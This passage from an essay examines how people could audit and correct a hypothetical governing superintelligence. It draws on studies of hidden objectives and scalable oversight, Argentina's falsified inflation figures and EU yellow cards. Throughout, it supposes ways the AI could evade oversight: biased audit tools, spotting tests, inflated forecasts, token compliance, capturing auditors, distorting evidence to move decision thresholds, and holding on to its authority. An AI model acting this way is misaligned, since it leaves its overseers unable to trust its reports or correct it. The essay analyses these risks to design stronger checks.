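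Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can introduce mistakes. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. Auditors spot 120 of those, but they also object to 490 (5 per cent) of the sound decisions, so only about one objection in five is justified. If the AI improves until only 20 decisions are wrong and the auditors are no more accurate than before, about one objection in forty is justified. Residents might by then have learned to ignore the auditors, even when they object to serious errors.

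The pattern of objections may be more informative than any single one. If auditors object at random because they don't understand the AI's reasons, their mistaken objections should be spread over every kind of decision. If the objections instead cluster around decisions that separate friends, the AI may be undervaluing friendship, even if it has a plausible answer to each complaint. The auditors might also share a prejudice, so a cluster would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the AI is at fault.

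### Auditing with the help of AI

Auditors will want AI tools, and could benefit greatly from them. Suppose auditors recognise only one in ten of the governing AI's subtler false records, and so have a 26 per cent chance of finding one in 150 draws. A tool that recognises eight in ten would raise that chance to 91 per cent. But if the governing AI built the tool, it could pass over the false records that matter most, and auditors who relied on it might stop reading the records themselves.

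People could test a tool by adding 50 false records to the file and counting how many it finds. This would expose an unreliable tool, but it would be a weaker test of whether the tool can find and report a superintelligence's falsehoods, because people can plant only the kinds of falsehood they can think of, and a tool built to deceive them might recognise the test.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This suggests that an auditing body would want much more than the right to question the governing AI. However, the teams were studying a model they could understand reasonably well, and the same access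 might reveal less about a superintelligence.

Larger differences in ability look harder to overcome. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which people trust each system that passes inspection to inspect the next, more capable one. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Across a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three others, including one that involved finding flaws deliberately hidden in code. These games are between language models, and a real auditing body could take months over a single question.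 But a superintelligence might be much more than 400 points ahead of its auditors.

Current law offers little guidance because its audit duties, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, apply to companies that develop AI, not to an AI that governs.

Residents could also narrow the gap by having the AI govern in ways that people can check. It might have to set one timetable for a whole season, instead of adjusting everyone's evenings daily, and use rules short enough for an auditor to apply by hand. This timetable would be worse in many small ways, such as more crowded trams and longer waits for some clinic appointments. But an auditor could work out from the rules alone whether two friends who used to finish work at the same time would ever do so again.

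## Who has authority to act on a detected error

Suppose an auditor shows from the season's timetable that the two friends will never share a free hour again. She finds thousands of other pairs like them and publishes the result. Everyone's evenings stay full because nobody has decided to change the timetable. Changing it takes authority to act, meaning both the recognised right and the practical power to stop or change a policy after people find an error.

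### From a finding to a correction

Somebody has to accept the finding, decide on a remedy, carry it out and confirm that it worked. These four steps may fall to different institutions, and a correction can stall at any of them.

Residents can accept a finding that the AI rejects. If the error is about values, the AI may agree that the friends no longer meet but deny that anything is wrong, so the rules have to state whose acceptance counts.

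As a remedy, residents might consider scrapping the schedule, keeping one evening a week free or letting friends ask for matching shifts. They can choose without the AI's permission, but they would want to know how each option would affect the clinics and trams, and the AI's forecasts are probably the best available. An AI aiming to keep its schedule could forecast disaster for every alternative.

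The AI's cooperation matters most in carrying out the remedy, because the AI writes the timetables. If residents order it to free Wednesday evenings, it could comply but schedule twice as much on Thursdays. People can manage without it only where they still know how to do the work themselves.

Confirming that the remedy worked takes time and independent measurement. Friendships that declined over ten years won't recover in six months, so an early survey could make a good remedy look useless. At this step, the AI only has to avoid interfering with the measurements.

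### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's false inflation figures went uncorrected for nearly eight years after they were detected, because only the government that had falsified them could correct them. According to Cavallo and Rigobon, Cavallo published rival price indexes online every day from March 2008, using prices from supermarket websites. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires its members to report accurate data, found Argentina in breach of that duty in July 2011. In February 2013 it formally censured the country and demanded corrections by 29 September (IMF, 2013).

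If Argentina still refused, the IMF could consider declaring it ineligible for loans and suspending its voting rights, as Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013) explained. That December the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina hadn't adopted the measures. But work on a new price index had begun, and the IMF set a new timetable to February 2015, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. When that timetable also ran out, the IMF allowed another year.

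The manipulation ended in December 2015 with a change of government. The new president, Mauricio Macri, had made repairing the statistics agency a key election promise, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina's improved inflation data passes IMF test*. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016 after concluding that the consumer price index met international standards (IMF, 2016).

The IMF could establish the error, list the remedies and eventually confirm that they had worked, but it couldn't carry them out. Its pressure had some effect, since it recognised "material progress" between 2013 and 2015. Macri's victory doesn't prove that voters cared much about statistics, but it put someone in office with the power to take over the agency. This suggests that communities under a governing AI could be worse placed than Argentina, because they may have no rival government ready to take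 office.

The election also left Argentina's executive in charge of the inflation measure used to judge it. The executive postponed a new price index in February 2026 without setting a new date, although the update had been among the country's technical commitments under an IMF programme, according to MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026). Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026) notes that the executive also appoints the head of the statistics agency.

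### Twelve parliaments and the right to strike

National parliaments in the European Union have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law concerns something the member states could handle themselves. Each country has two votes. If a third of the votes go against a proposal (a "yellow card"), the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must review it. The Commission may then keep, amend or withdraw the proposal.

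Parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, over Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike when companies operate across borders. Twelve of them objected, casting 19 votes when 18 were needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal but didn't accept the objection. Its *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013) maintains that Monti II broke no rule and attributes the withdrawal to a lack of support in the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. A spokesman said the parliaments' yellow card had played no part in the discussion, according to Agence Europe's *“Monti II” regulation, Commission backpedals* (2012).

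He may have been right. Monti II needed every government's support, and Poland, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic and Estonia had told the Commission they opposed it. No Czech or Estonian chamber was among the twelve that objected, so at least two governments opposed the proposal without a formal objection from their own parliaments. Chambers in Poland and the United Kingdom did object, which may have strengthened their governments' opposition.

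The Commission may also have been right that Monti II broke no rule. Many objections were about whether the law was wise or had a proper legal basis, and Rost cites legal scholars who think the parliaments used the procedure for broader political purposes. Something similar could happen in the twelve communities. The procedure only allows complaints that a rule was broken, so residents who dislike the schedule might have to argue that it breaks one, and the AI could truthfully answer that it doesn't.

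National parliaments have issued three yellow cards since 2009, and only the first, on Monti II, ended in withdrawal, according to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). In the same resolution, the European Parliament expresses concern that there is little evidence of the Commission significantly changing its proposals in response to parliaments' objections. When a conference of parliamentary committees recommended lowering the yellow card threshold to a quarter of the votes, the Commission opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. People designing a check on a governing AI should likewise expect the AI to take a position on how strong that check should be.

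### Five possible decision-makers

Communities could give the authority to act to any of five parties, or divide it among them.

| Who decides | Main strength | Likely failure | Effect on other communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected community | Its members live with the policy and can act quickly | Members may not notice the harm, or leaders may act for their own ends | Neighbours may bear part of the cost |
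| A council of communities | It can weigh effects that cross borders | Communities that benefit can outvote those that suffer | Its decision binds communities that disagree |
| A court | It hears both sides and gives reasons | It is slow and can enforce only existing rules | A precedent can protect them or spread a mistake |
| The auditing body | It knows the evidence best | It would have to judge its own work | One wrong finding could disrupt all of them |
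| The governing AI | It can act at once and foresee side effects | It would judge its own values by those same values | Its corrections and its mistakes reach everyone |

A council's voting rule can determine whether it stops a harmful policy or blocks a beneficial one. Suppose a policy lowers well-being by 9 units in each of four communities and raises it by 1 unit in each of the other eight. A majority vote would keep the policy, eight to four, even though it does far more harm than good. If any four communities could block a policy, these four would stop it. But they could also block a policy that lowered their own well-being by 1 unit each and raised the others' by 9 units each.

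Courts can be very slow. In 2007 a campaigning organisation's lawyer filed a complaint about Argentina's inflation figures. A court convicted Guillermo Moreno, the former domestic trade secretary, in August 2024 (MercoPress, 2024). He got a suspended three-year prison sentence and a six-year ban from public office, according to the Buenos Aires Times. He argued that prosecutors had no proof, and that half a year's events couldn't show how the statistics agency had worked under a whole government. An appeal court upheld the conviction in May 2025, leaving the supreme court as his only remaining appeal (Cholila Online, 2025). The case may deter other officials, but the figures had been corrected years before anyone was convicted.

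An auditing body with the power to stop policies could act on its findings immediately. But it would also gain influence each time it found an error, and be reluctant to admit that a remedy it had ordered didn't work. The AI would have much more reason to capture such a body than one that only publishes reports. Residents could let the auditors suspend a policy for a few weeks while a council or court decides what to do. They could also have a second team confirm the result.

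### Knowing better and being in charge

The AI's superior knowledge doesn't by itself give it authority to act on a detected error. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know far better than her patient whether an operation will prolong his life, but that doesn't give her the right to operate without his consent. Rost applies Estlund's point to a superintelligence, and it holds even if the AI's forecasts are perfect. If residents would rather have free evenings than somewhat better health, the AI's medical knowledge doesn't entitle it to overrule them.

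Rost finds the same distinction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but only to inform a sentence, not to determine it. Judges can keep to that distinction because they can assess a defendant without the program. People who can't assess a schedule for themselves may follow the AI's advice every time, even if they keep the formal right to reject it.

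Joseph Raz, who is more favourable to expert authority, argues that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning, because they can judge it by its record. This could justify letting an AI run the trams, because anyone can count the late arrivals. It is a weaker argument for letting the AI plan residents' evenings, because they can judge its record only if they can find out what their evenings would have been like without it.

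Estlund's point also applies to the auditors. They may know more than anyone else about how the schedule has affected friendships, but residents may still prefer to keep the schedule.

### How sure people need to be

People will seldom be certain that a policy is harmful. Let p be the probability that it contains a serious error. If they intervene and there was no error, they lose C, the cost of a needless intervention, so the expected loss from intervening is (1 − p)·C. If they do nothing and there was an error, they lose L, so the expected loss from doing nothing is p·L. Intervening is better when p·L is greater than (1 − p)·C, which is the same as

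p > C/(C + L)

If ignoring a real error does nine times as much harm as intervening needlessly, then C = 1 and L = 9, and people should act once the probability of an error exceeds 10 per cent. If they act right at that threshold, nine interventions in ten will be needless. Accepting this is reasonable for much the same reason as leaving a building when the fire alarm rings.

Given these stakes, even reassuring evidence may leave the chance of harm too high. In the earlier example, a survey that found no clear gap between communities lowered the estimated chance of harm from 50 to 30 per cent, which is still three times the threshold.

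The formula assumes that intervening removes the whole loss. If the AI carries out the remedy so badly that it removes only a third of the loss, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. An AI that obstructs a few remedies could therefore make people less willing to order others.

Suppose residents test 200 policies, 4 of which do as much harm as the evening schedule. They have unaltered figures, compare six communities with six others in each test, and investigate any gap of more than two standard errors in the harmful direction. They would detect about 3 of the 4 harmful policies and get 4 or 5 false alarms from the rest. Most of the alarms would be false, but stopping every policy that triggered an alarm would lose only 4 or 5 units and save more than 25.

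This calculation treats the harm from each needless intervention as separate and fixed, but in practice these harms might compound. Clinics that reorganise their staff five times a year will make mistakes, and families can't plan around a timetable that keeps changing. Interrupting good government can do more harm than a small error would. People can reduce this harm by trying a remedy in a few communities first and making it easy to reverse.

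### How the AI can move the threshold

An AI that controls the evidence can influence residents' estimates of both the probability of harm and the losses from a wrong decision. Suppose honest evidence would lead residents to put the chance of harm at 30 per cent, with C = 1 and L = 9, so that they intervene if their estimate is above 10 per cent. If distorted figures lower their estimate to 20 per cent, they will still intervene. If the AI instead persuades them that the loss from a needless intervention would be 3 units, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, and they will still intervene because their estimate is still 30 per cent. If the AI does both, they won't intervene, because their estimate of 20 per cent is below the threshold of 25 per cent.

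An auditor who examined either distortion alone might reasonably dismiss it as too small to change the decision. Larger distortions can make intervention almost impossible to justify. If residents come to believe that C is 9 and L is 1, they will want to be 90 per cent sure before they intervene.

The AI can also increase the harm that intervening would do without saying anything false, just by being good at its job. If people stop learning to write timetables and run clinics, stopping the AI really does become dangerous. Over twenty years C might rise from 1 to 9, which would raise the threshold from 10 to 50 per cent. Rost describes how legislatures might keep giving such a system new responsibilities because it had handled the previous ones well, until they had little authority left, even though they had approved every transfer democratically.

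Regular drills would help with both problems. For one week a year, each community could suspend the AI's schedule and run its shifts, clinics and deliveries by hand. The week would probably be inconvenient, but residents would learn how disruptive an interruption is without relying on the AI's estimate, and the practice would make a longer one less disruptive. Communities would have to keep the date from the AI, because it could otherwise leave the clinics short of supplies that week.

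### Refusing locally

A community that refuses a policy for itself doesn't have to prove that the policy is wrong or agree with the AI about the facts. Some members may think the schedule damages friendships and others may just dislike it, but they can all vote to keep their evenings free.

Something like this happened in the EU after national parliaments formally objected in 2013, through the "yellow card" procedure, to a plan for a European public prosecutor. In 2017 twenty member states went ahead among themselves while the others stayed out, so nobody had to settle whether the objectors were right.

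If one of twelve equal communities refuses a good policy, it does roughly a twelfth as much harm as stopping the policy everywhere would. The refusal also lets the other communities see what life is like without the policy, although a single exception is weak evidence.

Residents still need the AI's cooperation to refuse some policies. They can skip an exercise class without asking anyone, but they can't easily restore a common finishing time if the AI assigns the shifts. The AI could also pressure communities that refuse, as it could reference communities.

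A community may also ignore harm to its neighbours. Suppose refusing a policy needlessly would do 1 unit of harm to a community and 5 to its neighbours, while accepting a policy that contains an error would do 9 units of harm to the community and none to its neighbours. If the community counts only harm to itself, it should refuse when the chance of error exceeds 10 per cent. If it counts harm to everyone, the threshold is 6/(6 + 9), or 40 per cent. A community could reasonably refuse an evening schedule without giving a reason, but a council or court should have a say before a community refuses to treat its sewage.

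Local leaders can abuse the right to refuse. They might reject the AI's schools or message service to keep members ignorant of how other communities live, and then claim to be protecting local customs. Members should therefore keep the right to leave and to hear from outsiders, no matter what their community refuses, and they should vote on refusals by secret paper ballot.

Above all, the right to refuse can correct an error only if people want to use it. Residents who have learned to think a full calendar is normal won't vote against it.

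### Authority that lapses

A policy usually continues until somebody shows it does harm, so a lack of evidence favours the AI. Communities could reverse this by making the AI's authority over evenings lapse every three years unless they renew it based on independent evidence. An AI that wanted to keep that authority would then have a reason to help people measure how they live.

Rost discusses a precedent from the Roman Republic, which in extreme emergencies could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned immediately. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage over others was limited, his society expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and persist.

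A superintelligence might meet none of these conditions. Its authority could then expire with no practical effect, unless people could take over its work or it chose to stop. Rost allows that a capable AI might accept such limits after thinking about it, because keeping people's trust would help it govern. It would be as rash to rely on that as to assume that every superintelligence would resist.

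The communities would also have to agree on how much evidence they need to renew the AI's authority. Suppose they want the chance of harm to be below 10 per cent. In the earlier example, the starting chances were 50 per cent for no harm, 40 for an honest mistake and 10 for corrupted instruments. Repeated surveys that show no gap could nearly rule out an honest mistake, but they could not bring the total chance of harm below 10/(50 + 10), or about 17 per cent, because corrupted instruments would also show no gap. Residents would need a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the AI's records and internal workings. If that halved the odds that the AI had corrupted the instruments, the surveys could bring the chance of harm down to nearly 5/(50 + 5), or about 9 per cent.

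Such a strict rule would sometimes end good government. If the AI's medicine prevents one death a year per thousand people, a one-month lapse across 600,000 residents would lead to about 50 more deaths. Authority over medicine should therefore lapse separately from authority over evenings, after long notice and with human doctors ready to take over.

A small group could also exploit the rule. If renewal depends on one survey, whoever runs it can end a policy by delaying the report, or demand favours for publishing on time. Requiring reports from two teams would give each of them that power. If a report from either team were enough, the AI would have to corrupt only one. The communities could draw the survey team by lot and choose a replacement if it missed its deadline.

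If renewals go smoothly for thirty years, residents may start approving them without reading the evidence. A single vote on all policies would encourage this, since few residents would want to lose the clinics over a complaint about evenings. Separate votes on each policy would be easier to take seriously.

### Checks that fail together

Rost argues that a superintelligence would undermine several checks at once. He divides accountability, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, into transparency, answerability and sanction. People must be able to see what an institution does and why, make it justify its decisions, and impose consequences if it does badly. In human institutions, one of these can fail while the others still work. For example, a central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and later replace them.

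All three depend on overseers who can evaluate the institution's performance. If people can't understand a superintelligence's reasons, publishing them won't help, and people can't tell a good justification from a bad one or know when to impose a sanction. Rost adds that there is no equivalent to replacing the person in charge when no person runs the institution.

Checks that share a weakness could fail together far more often than independent ones. Suppose there are three checks and each fails one time in five. If they fail independently, all three fail together less than once in a hundred times. If three quarters of each check's failures happen because overseers can't evaluate the AI, and this problem always disables all three, they fail together about 15 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would hardly lower that figure.

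Rost arguably builds this result into his definitions. He calls a difference in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate an institution well enough for the usual checks to work, so it follows almost immediately that the checks fail. He considers a related objection, that a ruler nobody can understand is bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory, and replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. His reply shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not how far a particular superintelligence would exceed its overseers on a particular task. For example, people might be able to evaluate its tram timetable but not its plan for preventing epidemics.

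Argentina also shows that checks can fail together even when no superior intelligence is involved. For years, no domestic institution stopped the manipulation. Critics understood exactly what was wrong but lacked the power to correct it. Overseers of a governing AI could lack both understanding and power, and better explanations from the AI would give them only understanding.

Rost considers sanction the easiest of the three to preserve, provided the AI can't evade it. Local refusal and lapsing authority support this view, because people can use both without following the AI's reasoning. But if residents imposed sanctions without any evaluation, such as by ending one policy in ten by lottery, they would avoid Rost's problem and end good policies as often as bad ones. To do better, they have to recognise at least some harms without the AI's help, as the two friends can when they notice that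 they no longer meet.
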